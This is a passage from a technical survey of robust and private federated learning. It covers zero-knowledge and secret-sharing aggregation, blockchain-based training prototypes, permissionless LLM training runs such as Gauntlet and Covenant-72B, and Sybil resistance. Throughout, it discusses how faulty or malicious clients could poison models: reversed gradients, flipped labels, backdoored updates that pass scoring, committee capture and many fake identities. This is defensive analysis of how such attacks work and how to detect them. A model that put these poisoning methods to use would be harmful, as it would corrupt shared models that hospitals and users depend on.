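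The four hospitals sent +0.10, +0.12, +0.08 and −0.40. A server that saw only the sum, −0.10, could not tell whether every hospital had sent −0.025 instead. No aggregation rule can find an outlier from the sum alone, and a faulty hospital that sent −1,000 would ruin the result.

Some checks are still possible because they involve only one update at a time. A client can prove in zero knowledge that its hidden update has a norm below a fixed limit. Norm-bounding, which worked well when few clients were faulty, can therefore be used with secure aggregation.

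Clients can also prove how well their hidden models perform. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), clients prove their models' accuracy on a public dataset. A client could train specifically for that dataset, so Liang and colleagues make the trainer commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test data. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) has clients prove that their models are similar to one trained on clean data, and acknowledges the concern that this may suppress what is unique to outlier datasets.

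Krum requires the server to know the distances between updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) describes a way for the server to learn these distances without seeing the updates. Each client splits its update into shares and sends one to each of the other clients, so that a small group of clients can't reconstruct the update. The clients compute with the shares, and the server combines their results into distances. The server then uses the distances for nearest-neighbour mixing and Krum, again without seeing the updates.

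The server can still infer something about individual updates from the distances between them. Suppose it learns every distance between the four hospitals' updates, excludes the fourth hospital and obtains the average of the other three, which is 0.10. The first hospital's update is 0.02 away from both the second and the third, which are 0.04 apart, so it lies midway between them and must equal the average, 0.10. The fourth is 0.50 away from the first, so it is either −0.40 or +0.60. The server can infer much less from distances when the model has many parameters, but it can still tell which hospital's update is unusual.

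Egger and Bitar's protocol requires n to be greater than both 3f and 2(z+f), where z is the number of clients that may collude by pooling what they know. With 40 clients and f = 10, up to nine may collude with each other, but none may collude with the server. In a test on MNIST with these numbers and data that differed strongly between clients, mixing raised the accuracy of multi-Krum under the reversal attack from 45.5% to 60.0%. The lower figure also represents two earlier private protocols, BREA and ByzSecAgg, which use multi-Krum without mixing.

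Mixing takes a lot of communication here, on the order of n² times the size of an update for each client, compared with n times for BREA. Ignoring constant factors, each of 40 clients would communicate the equivalent of 1,600 updates per round, or 6.4 gigabytes for a model with a million parameters. Egger and Bitar reduce this by having each client report only how its loss changes when the model moves in a few random directions. In the MNIST test, 64 such numbers replaced a gradient of 7,840 numbers.

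*Giskard*, a protocol by Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), reveals less and needs no server. It finds the median of each parameter by counting. For the four hospitals, the participants might first count how many values are at most 0. Only one is, so the median must be higher. They then count how many are at most 0.5, find that all four are, and keep halving the range. Small committees add up the answers without seeing any individual one, and publish each count with random noise for differential privacy. The protocol tolerates faults in just under a quarter of the participants.

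Touat and colleagues calculate that with 10% of participants faulty, a participant may have to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a group of 1,000, and 1.99 terabytes in a group of a million. These are worst cases, but they cover the median of only one parameter, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Having a single committee do all the work would require up to 722 times as much data per participant.

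Privacy also limits the choice of aggregation rule. With 25 of 100 participants faulty, Giskard's median reached 96% accuracy on MNIST under the reversal attack when data differed moderately between participants, but only 18% when they differed strongly. A more elaborate rule, CAF, reached 97% in the second case, but Touat and colleagues think it requires too much computation to run on hidden updates. Giskard's median is better suited to differential privacy because it adds noise only to the counts. In a test with 11,850 clients and weak privacy, it reached 63.1% under the reversal attack, compared with 16.0% for CAF when each client had to add noise to its own update.

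*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) hides clients' updates from the public but not from the server. Clients send their updates to the server and publish commitments to them on a board where nobody can change or delete entries, such as a blockchain. Each client scales its update to a fixed length before submitting it and commits separately to the original length. The server checks the scaled length, adds up the scaled updates, and excludes those whose direction differs too much from that of the sum. It then proves in zero knowledge that it included every submission in this calculation and followed the rule. The paper reports an average accuracy loss below 4% under attack, and proofs that take minutes to produce and check.

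After scaling, the four hospitals' updates become +1, +1, +1 and −1, which sum to 2. The server excludes the fourth hospital's update and can prove that it did so correctly, whether that hospital is faulty or simply treats children. The protocol also hides which updates the server rejected, even from the clients that sent them. This makes it harder for attackers to adapt, but an honest children's hospital would also not find out that its update was excluded.

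## Prototypes that add a blockchain to federated learning

Most of the robust aggregation rules described above rely on a trusted server. Hospitals that can't agree on who should run it could set up several servers and use a blockchain to keep them consistent. These systems do two jobs, which their designers often merge. The first is agreeing on which updates arrived and how the servers combined them, and the second is judging whether an update is good enough to include.

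Consensus suits the first job. Suppose several servers take the median of the four hospitals' updates, which were +0.10, +0.12, +0.08 and −0.40. A server with all four updates gets 0.09, one missing the fourth gets 0.10, and one missing the second gets 0.08. Once the servers agree on the set, every correct server computes the same result, and anyone who holds the set can repeat the calculation. The servers are then replicas in Schneider's sense, with the updates as their inputs. The calculation uses only the updates, so nobody needs to see the hospitals' records.

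The second job has no common input, so two hospitals that test the same update on their own patients' data may reach different verdicts even if neither is faulty. A consensus protocol can make them adopt the same verdict without ensuring that it is correct.

### One round of Fantastyc

Some early designs wrote whole updates to the blockchain. Every node then had to store them, which limited these systems to small models. Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastyc*, write only hashes to the chain and keep the updates and models in separate storage. A round works as follows, where f is the number of servers that may be faulty:

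1. Each selected client fetches the current model, trains it on its own data, signs its update and sends it to all servers.
2. Each server checks that the update has the right format and comes from a selected client. It puts the update in storage and sends the other servers a signed hash.
3. When a server has f+1 signed hashes of an update, they form a certificate. At least one comes from a correct server, so the update can be retrieved.
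4. A server with enough certificates writes a list of them to the blockchain, along with the clients for the next round. The first valid list on the chain counts.
5. Every server fetches the updates on that list and takes their coordinate-wise median.
6. The servers exchange their models and sign the ones that match their own. Clients accept a model that has f+1 signatures.

The match in step 6 is approximate because rounding can make servers compute slightly different models from identical updates. Boitier and colleagues saw differences up to the third decimal place in models with 500,000 parameters. A server therefore signs any model within a small distance ε of its own. If ε is too small, training may stop because no model gets enough signatures. A larger ε gives faulty servers more room to alter the model.

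Clients, servers and storage machines have separate fault bounds:

- The median needs at least 2f+1 updates to withstand f faulty clients. If faulty clients may also stay silent, the servers have to select more clients than that.
- To withstand f faulty servers, there must be 2f+1. If f of them never answer, the other f+1 can still sign a model.
- To withstand f faulty storage machines, f+1 are enough. A reader can compare data with their hash, so one correct copy will do.

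The servers need fewer than the 3f+1 required in the Byzantine generals problem because the blockchain orders the lists for them. But the blockchain's own consensus protocol still needs more than two thirds of its nodes to be correct. In the tests, one machine could host several nodes, and each node ran a server, the blockchain software and a storage service. Sixteen nodes can therefore tolerate seven faults if only the server software fails, but only five if whole nodes fail.

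Boitier and colleagues acknowledge that the servers can't check whether an update is consistent with legitimate training data. A certificate shows that a selected client sent a well-formed update and that the update is in storage. A harmful update gets the same permanent record as a good one, just as a false report from an oracle would. The record still helps work out what each client contributed, for instance so that the client can be paid. Some live networks pay clients in tokens.

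The accuracy tests used handwritten digits from 3,579 writers, divided by writer, so clients' data differed naturally. The model had 1.7 million parameters, and 50 clients took part in each round. Faulty clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by five. Accuracies after 500 rounds are in per cent:

| Faulty clients out of 50 | Averaging | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 96.3 |
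| 20 | 10.0 | 94.7 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The median lowers accuracy by about two points when there is no attack, and it fails once most clients are faulty, as expected. But the attack is crude, and these tests used a single server, so they don't measure how replication affects accuracy.

Boitier and colleagues measured the overhead of replication separately, using simulated clients and machines in up to four world regions. For 500 rounds with a 12-megabyte model and 50 clients per round, communication took 3.4 hours with one server, 5 hours with four nodes and 13 hours with 16. It grew mainly because servers sent one another whole models. The time to add a block did not depend on model size. Sixteen nodes was the practical limit, because with more, the rented machines hosting them ran out of resources and delays rose quickly.

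### One common model without a server

When clients exchange updates directly, equivocation is a threat again. Averaging agreement lets them learn without identical models, but they may need identical models if they act on them together. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of sensors whose models classify the same target differently. The paper's system, DFL-C, makes all honest clients compute the same model. It uses a consensus protocol but no blockchain.

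DFL-C needs at least 3f+1 clients and assumes that messages arrive eventually, with no limit on the delay. In each round:

1. Each client trains the common model and broadcasts its update.
2. Clients repeat the updates they receive to everyone else. An update can be accepted only if n−f clients have repeated the same version of it.
3. The clients vote on which updates to include and end up with the same set of at least n−f.
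4. Each client scores the updates in the set, combines them with weights that depend on the scores, and gets the same new model.

Step 2 stops equivocation. Suppose one of four clients is faulty and sends one version of its update to two honest clients and another version to the third. A client accepts a version only if three clients repeat it. The first version can reach three if the faulty client repeats it too, but the second can reach two at most. The honest clients may therefore accept the first version or neither, but not both.

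Faulty clients can make up a larger share of the agreed set than of all clients. With ten clients and f = 3, the set may contain only seven updates, three of them faulty. Honest updates are still the majority, but the faulty share rises from 30% to 43%. By the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, no algorithm can then guarantee a bounded error unless B² is below one third, so the clients' data must not differ too much.

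The scores in step 4 are part of the second job. Each update gets one score for closeness to its nearest neighbours, as in Krum, and another for how little the client's updates have changed over recent rounds. Suppose the four hospitals used DFL-C with f = 1 and a distance scaling constant of 0.1, and all four were equally stable. Even if the fourth were an honest children's hospital, its weight would approach 10%, compared with 25% in an unweighted average.

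DFL-C also uses these scores to speed up consensus. Clients process messages about high-scoring updates first and may finish before the low-scoring ones are ready. The agreed set therefore depends on the scores, so an unusual client's update is more likely to be left out, and it gets a low weight if it is included.

Li and colleagues tested DFL-C with 4 to 13 clients. The table shows results for ten clients and a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. BALANCE is an earlier method in which clients combine updates only from their neighbours, so their models differ, and its figures are averages over clients. Accuracies are in per cent:

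| Clients' data | DFL-C, no attack | DFL-C, wrong labels | BALANCE, no attack | BALANCE, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distribution | 89.1 | 88.6 | 86 | 82 |
| Moderate differences | 79.9 | 79.2 | 77 | 71 |
| Strong differences | 69.4 | 68.3 | 63 | 55 |

In the bottom right cell, BALANCE's accuracy ranged from 35% for the worst client to 69% for the best. DFL-C avoids such gaps. But each BALANCE client received updates from only five neighbours, so some of DFL-C's advantage may come from using more updates. Strong differences in data lowered DFL-C's accuracy by about 20 points, far more than the attack did. The comparison does not include DFL-C without its scores, so it is unclear how much of that drop the scores caused.

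Consensus took tens of milliseconds for the smallest model and between a few seconds and tens of seconds for larger ones. Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that took one to four hours to run a round of training. On graphics processors, training took only 3 to 10 seconds, so consensus on a large model could take longer than training. The number of messages per client grows with the square of the number of clients, and Li and colleagues leave much larger networks to future work.

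### Servers that keep different models

Some of the researchers behind Fantastyc have since designed a protocol that needs neither a blockchain nor consensus (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*). It uses more than 3f servers, of which f may be Byzantine, and lets each server end a round with a slightly different model. Clients may crash, but the protocol assumes that they never send false updates.

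The servers see only sums of masked updates, so equivocation also becomes a privacy risk. A faulty server that obtained two sums differing by one client could subtract them and recover that client's update. To prevent this without a vote, a public function assigns each client to one server and reshuffles the assignments every round. Removing the masks from a sum takes contributions from n−f servers. With four servers and f = 1, unmasking two different sums would require six contributions, but only five are available because the three honest servers contribute to one sum each and the faulty server contributes to both.

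Each server also has to prove to clients that it computed its model correctly. Other servers check the calculation, and n−f of them sign the result. This does much of the first job without consensus, because a client only needs to know that its model is a correct combination of real updates, even if other clients receive a slightly different one.

Del Pozzo and colleagues also show that the choice of which updates to wait for can bias a model. They simulated 1,500 clients and one server. The faster half held only the digits 0 to 4, and the slower half only 5 to 9. When the server used the first updates to arrive, accuracy was about 50%, because the model never learned the slow clients' digits. Accuracy reached 98.0% when the server waited for more updates and preferred clients it had used least. Fantastyc and DFL-C can also proceed before all updates arrive, so slow clients with unusual data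 may be at a disadvantage.

The formal problem Del Pozzo and colleagues set out to solve leaves less room for such differences. They assume Gupta and Vaidya's 2f-redundancy condition, where f is the number of clients that may crash. With 1,000 clients and f = 249, any 502 would have to determine the same best model as all 1,000. The digit test falls far short of this condition, and the method worked there because the slow clients eventually responded.

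In further tests, one to three servers stopped after round 10, and the accuracy of the others did not drop. In another test, one server deliberately used only fast clients, whose data covered half of the classes. The other servers' accuracy fluctuated more from round to round, but its peak did not clearly fall. When clients held plenty of data, preparing the masks took them about a tenth as long as training. None of the tests included malicious clients. Since the servers average updates they can't see, one such client could presumably ruin the model.

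### A committee that tests updates on its own data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, describe a system called BFLC that puts both jobs on a blockchain. A committee of clients judges the updates:

1. Clients outside the committee train the model and send it their updates.
2. Each committee member measures the accuracy of every update on its own data.
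3. The median of the members' measurements becomes the update's score.
4. The committee records updates with good enough scores on the blockchain and combines them into the new model.
5. The clients with the highest scores form the next committee.

A committee reduces the number of evaluations. If 80 clients train and 20 judge, the committee makes 1,600 evaluations, compared with 10,000 if all 100 clients judged all updates. Li and colleagues (2020) also argue that an honest majority on the first committee is enough to keep malicious clients off every later one, since an honest majority would never give them high scores. This holds only if honest members can recognise a malicious client from its score.

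A small example shows what else the scores measure. Suppose five urban hospitals form the committee and a rural hospital submits an update. At every hospital, 10% of patients have a fever and a rash. At the urban hospitals, 90% of these patients have a viral infection and 10% have a tick-borne one. At the rural hospital, 30% have the viral infection and 70% have the tick-borne one. The current model predicts a viral infection for every patient with a fever and a rash, and it is right about 90% of other patients. The rural update makes the model predict a tick-borne infection for these patients with a fever and a rash and changes nothing else.

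| Tested on | Current model | With the rural update |
|---|---|---|
| Urban patients | 90% | 82% |
| Rural patients | 84% | 88% |

All five members measure 82%, so the score is 82%. If the committee requires an update to be at least as accurate as the current model, it rejects this one unanimously. Everyone involved is honest, every measurement is correct, and the blockchain records the result accurately, but rural patients with tick-borne infections still get the wrong diagnosis.

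Replacing one urban member with a rural one would not change the median, but a committee with three rural members would accept the update. The rural hospital is unlikely to join the committee because its scores are low. Li and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that electing members by score may make the sampling of clients more uneven. Unlike the rural update, an update with a backdoor that does not affect predictions for ordinary urban cases would score 90% and pass. Adding each patient's district to the records might help, because the rural update could then leave predictions for urban patients unchanged.

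The published test of BFLC simulated 900 devices, with handwritten characters from different writers distributed unevenly among them. Without an attack, BFLC reached 89.3% to 90.0% accuracy, at most 0.7 percentage points less than ordinary federated learning. In the attack, malicious clients sent random noise as updates, and malicious committee members gave these updates scores of 90% to 100%. BFLC withstood a larger share of malicious clients than averaging or the coordinate-wise median did.

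That is an advantage against noise, but noise is easy to recognise. Accuracy over all writers also doesn't show whether the committee rejected unusual writers, as the urban hospitals did.

Attackers could also behave normally until they hold a majority of the committee. Li and colleagues (2020) calculate that this majority is unlikely with 1,000 participants who all perform about equally well, unless more than half are malicious. Their attack test was smaller, with about 90 participants per round and 18 committee members. If 40% of those participants were malicious and the committee were drawn at random, attackers would have a majority in about one round in ten. One such round might be enough for them to keep control, because the committee chooses its successors.

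### Adapting PBFT to judge updates

BFLC runs on a blockchain that uses PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol, to agree on blocks. Che, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee*, adapt PBFT itself to the selection of updates. In their system, CMFL, committee members also train the model on their own data. A client's score is 1 divided by the average squared distance between its gradient and the members' gradients. After the members have exchanged their scores:

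1. A randomly chosen member, the primary, proposes a set of updates to combine.
2. The other members compare this set with the one they computed themselves.
3. Members whose set matches combine the updates and report the result to the primary.
4. If more than half of the committee reports the same result, it becomes the new model. Otherwise, another member becomes primary and the vote is repeated.

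The committee then votes in the same way on its successors.

This is weaker than PBFT in two ways. First, Che and colleagues reason that honest members compute the same set because every member broadcasts its scores, but no step in the protocol prevents a faulty member from sending different scores to different members. Second, averaging the distances lets one faulty member distort a client's score. If four members are at a squared distance of 1 from a client and the fifth reports 996, the average is 200 and the client's score falls from 1 to 0.005. The faulty member could do this to every honest client and so move its accomplices to the top of the ranking. Using the median, as BFLC does, would prevent this.

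CMFL can select updates by either of two opposite rules. One accepts the updates closest to the committee's and is meant for training under attack. The other accepts those farthest away. Che and colleagues report that the model learns faster and better under this second rule when nobody attacks, because distant updates contain more that the model has yet to learn. They concede that clients that clearly differ from the rest are hard to select under the first rule. The operator has to know whether there are attackers before choosing a rule, and can't learn this from the score.

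### Voting with a shared judge

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) replaces each client's private data with a public dataset supplied by whoever requests the training. Each client trains the initial model on this dataset and computes 45 statistics that describe how the gradients change. The client uses these statistics to train a judge, an algorithm that flags unusual values. The clients test one another's judges on other public data and choose one by encrypted vote. They then apply it to every update and average the updates that more than half of them accept.

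Once the clients have chosen a judge, this vote is close to the first job. All honest clients run the same judge on the same update and public data, so they should reach the same verdict, and the vote protects against clients that misreport it. Whether the verdict is right depends on the public dataset. If it contains only urban patients, the judge may flag the rural update, and all clients will agree on that verdict.

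Carney and colleagues object that an earlier system's test data might be unrepresentative or poisoned. The same objection applies to FIDELIS, even though it chooses its judge by consensus, because all the candidates learn from the same dataset. They report that FIDELIS detects poisoned updates with high accuracy, but they consider only attackers that flip labels and otherwise follow the protocol.

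### The six assumptions and the two jobs

| Assumption | Agreeing on the updates and their combination | Judging whether an update is good |
|---|---|---|
| Correct participants produce the same output | Holds for servers with the same updates, apart from rounding | Fails if members test updates on different data; holds with a shared judge and dataset |
| Anyone can check a proposal | Holds for anyone who can read the updates | Fails, because a check against the client's real population needs data that others lack |
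| The number of faulty participants is bounded | Needed for servers and blockchain nodes | Needed for the committee, but even a fully honest one can reject a good update |
| A participant is either correct or arbitrarily faulty | Fits servers well | Fits poorly, since an honest client with unusual data looks faulty |
| Participants need exact agreement | Needed for a single official model, but not for learning | Members can agree exactly on a wrong verdict |
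| Messages are authentic and eventually arrive | Needed, but leaving out slow clients can bias the model | Needed, and an update that arrives too late gets no verdict |

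## Training systems in operation

A training system that has run for months shows which assumptions its engineers were willing to rely on. It is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a good final model may mean either that the defences stopped attacks or that nobody attacked.

The most ambitious examples come from blockchain projects that train language models. Their runs are permissionless, so anyone can register and take part without approval or proof of identity. Clients earn tokens they can sell. By contrast, the operators of phone keyboards and hospital networks decide who takes part and mostly rely on other protections.

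### How Gauntlet scores updates

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a mechanism that decides which updates go into the model and how much each client earns. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants for AI-related work. The training data are public web text, and a computer called the validator tests the updates. A round works as follows:

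1. Each client gets its own assigned portion of the text, trains on it, and uploads its update to cloud storage within a short time window. It may also train on other text.
2. The validator runs cheap checks on many clients. It looks at whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the client's copy of the model is up to date.
3. It picks five clients at random and measures how much each update lowers the model's loss, both on the client's assigned text and on random text.
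4. It ranks the five by their results on random text and adjusts their long-term ratings.
5. It scales the updates of the 15 clients with the best overall scores to equal length and averages them.
6. Every parameter then moves by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of the average.

For an update u and a sample of text D, the loss score in step 3 is

LossScore(u, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β·u, D)

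where θ is the current model, L is the loss and β is a step size smaller than the one used in training. A positive score means that the update improved the model on that text.

Suppose the loss is 3.000 on both samples, and a client's update lowers it to 2.996 on the assigned text and 2.997 on the random text. The scores are 0.004 and 0.003. The higher score on the assigned text suggests that the client did train on it, so the validator records +1. Otherwise it records −1. A running average μ of these results tracks each client's behaviour:

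μ ← γ·μ + (1 − γ)·(±1)

where γ sets how slowly the average changes. The client's overall score is μ times its rating.

This guards against clients that copy another client's update, or register twice and send the same update under both names. A copied update should improve the two samples about equally, so the results are +1 and −1 about equally often and μ stays near zero. Failing a check that takes little compute multiplies μ by 0.75, so three failures in a row cut it to 42% of its value.

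The validator uses ranks because loss scores vary widely from round to round, even when a client changes nothing. Unlike a proof of training, the validator does not check that a client followed a prescribed program. A client with faster hardware or better settings may send a better update and earn more.

Most updates enter the model without a loss test. If the validator tests five clients and averages 15 updates, at least ten of the 15 are included because of their clients' past records. A client could therefore build up a good record and then send a harmful update. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that one bad update can do damage before the validator lowers the client's score, and that some malicious behaviour may escape detection. They consider more sophisticated Byzantine-robust rules too slow or too resource-intensive, and rely on equal update lengths and the sign step to limit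 the damage.

### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

The first run with Gauntlet trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The developers themselves reported all results for this run and the next. On three multiple-choice tests (HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy), the model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2. A model trained by a standard centralised method for the same number of steps scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9. The centralised model used 120 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The developers can't measure how much text the clients used but estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens, so open training may have needed more data for the same result.

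The developers also tested the ratings by simulating three clients, none of them an attacker. A client that trained on twice as much text was rated higher than the default client, and one whose model was three rounds out of date was rated lower. The developers state that scaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine clients in practice, but they give no figures.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run on the same blockchain. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In each round, clients trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, compressed more than 146-fold. Gauntlet again chose up to 20 updates per round and scaled them relative to their median length.

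The developers compared the result with two models trained in data centres, K2 by the LLM360 project and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Scores are in per cent:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
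| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B outscores K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. The developers call it "broadly competitive" but concede that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different text. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark considers Covenant-72B a bit old-fashioned for 2026 and notes that it was trained on perhaps 160 chips, whereas leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He repeats the developers' scores and did not test the model himself.

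The weights are public, so anyone can check the benchmark scores. Those scores don't measure how well Gauntlet works against attackers, because there was no comparison run without it or with known attackers. An average of 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these went into the model. The rest failed a check, scored too low or exceeded the cap of 20, so the number of rejections is not a measure of how many clients were malicious.

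Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), written while the run was under way, describes this network as the largest active one of its kind, with about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre. An attacker gains little by sabotaging a model that few people depend on, and clients could earn money by helping.

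### Public data make updates comparable

Gauntlet's loss test resembles Bant's, but representative test data are easier to find because the validator and the clients draw on the same public text. Lidin and colleagues (2025) assume that each client's data are an independent sample from one distribution, so they expect valid updates to have similar lengths. The early proofs for Krum and the median make the same assumption about the data.

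The four hospitals could not use Gauntlet in this form. To detect copied updates by comparing assigned with random data, the validator would need each hospital's patient records. Even without that check, it would need a sample of records to rank the hospitals, and as with Bant, an unrepresentative sample could put an honest children's hospital last. Even if that hospital's update were included, scaling it to the same length as the others would remove the information about how poorly the current model fits the children's records.

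Covenant-72B shows that strangers can share the computation for training a large model when the data are public. Federated learning is meant to let participants learn from data they keep private, and Covenant-72B provides little evidence on whether strangers can do that.

Another Bittensor project, described in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), uses public data for a stricter check. Each client trains only some of the model's layers. A validator picks a client at random, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Clients don't know when a validator is watching, so they can't behave well only during checks. The validator expects nearly the same output, which makes IOTA closer to state machine replication than Gauntlet is, but also prevents clients from improving on the prescribed method. A central coordinator assigns the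 layers and starts each stage. Quinque and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

### The validator with the most stake

Bittensor has several validators, which deposit tokens as a stake. A consensus mechanism combines their scores to determine what clients earn. But the model depends on a single validator. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the highest stake supplied the list of 15 clients and the official copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues (2025) say they did this for simplicity and that later versions could decentralise these tasks.

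In training, this validator acts as the trusted server of ordinary federated learning. It can also fail by accident. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, mentions that validators were unstable, for instance because they ran out of memory, and that this could put clients' models out of sync.

The stake is meant to discourage dishonest validators. Lidin and colleagues (2025) describe it as tokens placed at risk, but according to the documentation of C-SWON, another project built on Bittensor, the network cannot confiscate stake automatically. If that is right, a dishonest validator risks its future earnings more than its stake.

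Confiscating deposits would be hard to apply to training. A blockchain can take the deposit of a participant that equivocates, because two conflicting messages with the same signature prove the fault. A low loss score does not prove a fault, since it may result from noise or unusual data. A validator's scores are not proof either, because they depend on the text it happened to sample.

A high stake doesn't make a validator's judgement more accurate either. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed blockchain records from all 64 active Bittensor subnets, the separate projects that share the network, and found that stake and rewards were highly concentrated and that rewards depended far more on stake than on quality. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which also develops blockchain-based AI. Their result concerns the network as a whole, not the updates that Gauntlet selected.

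According to The Block, a news site, Bittensor allowed only selected participants to approve changes to its ledger and planned to move to a system based on stake. In April 2026, a public dispute broke out over control of the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter run, left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the three-person group that manages upgrades and of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects.

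Steeves replied that he can't suspend payments. *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (The Block, 2026) reports that he said he had sold some of his holdings in those projects, which affects payments as any other sale would. He did not respond to the broader charge about governance. The public record does not show who is right, and the dispute doesn't affect the quality of the finished model. But the security of such a run also depends on who can change the software and the payments, and no limit on the number of faulty clients covers that.

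### One owner, many identities

All the proofs about f faulty clients assume that the server can count clients. In a permissionless system, one person can register as many clients. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having about the same resources.

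Blockchains avoid the problem by tying influence to a resource instead of counting identities. In Bitcoin, a participant with 10% of the computing power finds about 10% of the blocks, whether under one name or a thousand. Proof of stake works the same way with deposited tokens. Both systems are safe as long as honest participants hold enough of the resource, usually more than half or two thirds. The resource gives influence only over the order of transactions, not over which ones are valid.

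A fee for each identity is weaker than that. Suppose registration costs $100 and 80 honest clients take part. An attacker can control 20% of all clients for $2,000, or half of them for $8,000. The attacker profits if each new client earns more than $100 before the validator catches it.

Weighting clients by stake would stop an attacker from gaining influence by splitting one deposit among many identities. But it would limit only cheaters' influence, because stake is unrelated to data quality. Suppose ten hospitals deposit equal stakes and six of them use record-keeping software that swaps two diagnoses. None of them is cheating, but 60% of the updates are wrong, and no node can reject a wrong diagnosis the way it rejects an invalid payment.

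Gauntlet gives each identity different text to train on, so running extra identities takes extra computation. It pays each client in proportion to the square of how far its score exceeds the lowest in the group. Someone with ten processors therefore earns more from one strong client than from ten weak ones if the strong client's margin over the lowest score is more than about 3.2 times a weak client's, since 3.2² is roughly 10. Lidin and colleagues (2025) intend this to favour a few strong clients, but they don't report whether ten times the hardware raises the margin that much.

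This works on people who want to earn tokens, but a saboteur may be willing to lose money. In the 72-billion-parameter run, about 17 updates went into the model per round, so nine clients made up a majority. They would have needed 72 processors between them, and they would have had to submit updates good enough to be selected until they were ready to attack. That is expensive for an individual but cheap compared with the 250 million phones that, by Shejwalkar and colleagues' calculation, make up a quarter of Google's keyboard users.

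The number of identities is also a poor measure of the number of independent participants. The developers counted at least 70 identities over the whole run and call this a lower bound on participants, because identities can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reports a more recent open run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Anyone could contribute, but a single service called the Authorizer admitted each machine, verified its software package and assigned it part of the model. This check resembles the attestation of trusted hardware, and it protects the run only if the Authorizer can tell the genuine package from a program that imitates it.

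The loss stayed close to that of a centralised run, which is good evidence that training can work even when machines often drop out. In tests with a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in averaging. But a consensus protocol also has to handle machines that send false information, which are a harder problem than machines that disappear.

Each machine in Agora holds only one part of the model so that no participant can take the whole, but someone with enough identities could collect all the parts. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes to prevent this by repeatedly transforming the parts so that those collected at different times don't fit together. This defence still assumes that most participants are honest, and its tests ran on a single machine.

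### Phones

Google's keyboard is the best-documented system that trains on private data from millions of people. Google's 2019 paper *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz et al.) describes how the system admits phones. Phones take part anonymously, so the server can't check who owns them. It uses Android's attestation service to help confirm that each request comes from a genuine device running the genuine app. An attacker therefore can't simulate a million phones on one computer without getting around the attestation.

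Attestation makes Sybil attacks more expensive without requiring users to identify themselves or pay, but it doesn't verify what people type. Bonawitz and others mention that an attacker could steer a model with many unmodified phones, but treat that attack as outside their paper's scope.

Google also limits the length of each phone's update. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and others, 2023) describes the method and covers more than 20 models in actual use. To provide differential privacy, the system shortens long updates to a maximum length, sums all the updates, adds random noise and makes phones wait before they take part again. Shortening updates is a form of norm-bounding, which did well in the 2021 study, so it also gives the keyboard some protection against harmful updates.

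Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which rules out the median and Krum in their usual form. Neither paper describes a rule that compares phones' updates and discards outliers. Omitting such a rule is reasonable if the share of faulty phones is small, since the rule could discard updates from people who write in a rare dialect. The omission is less reassuring where backdoors are concerned, because an update can carry a backdoor without being unusually long.

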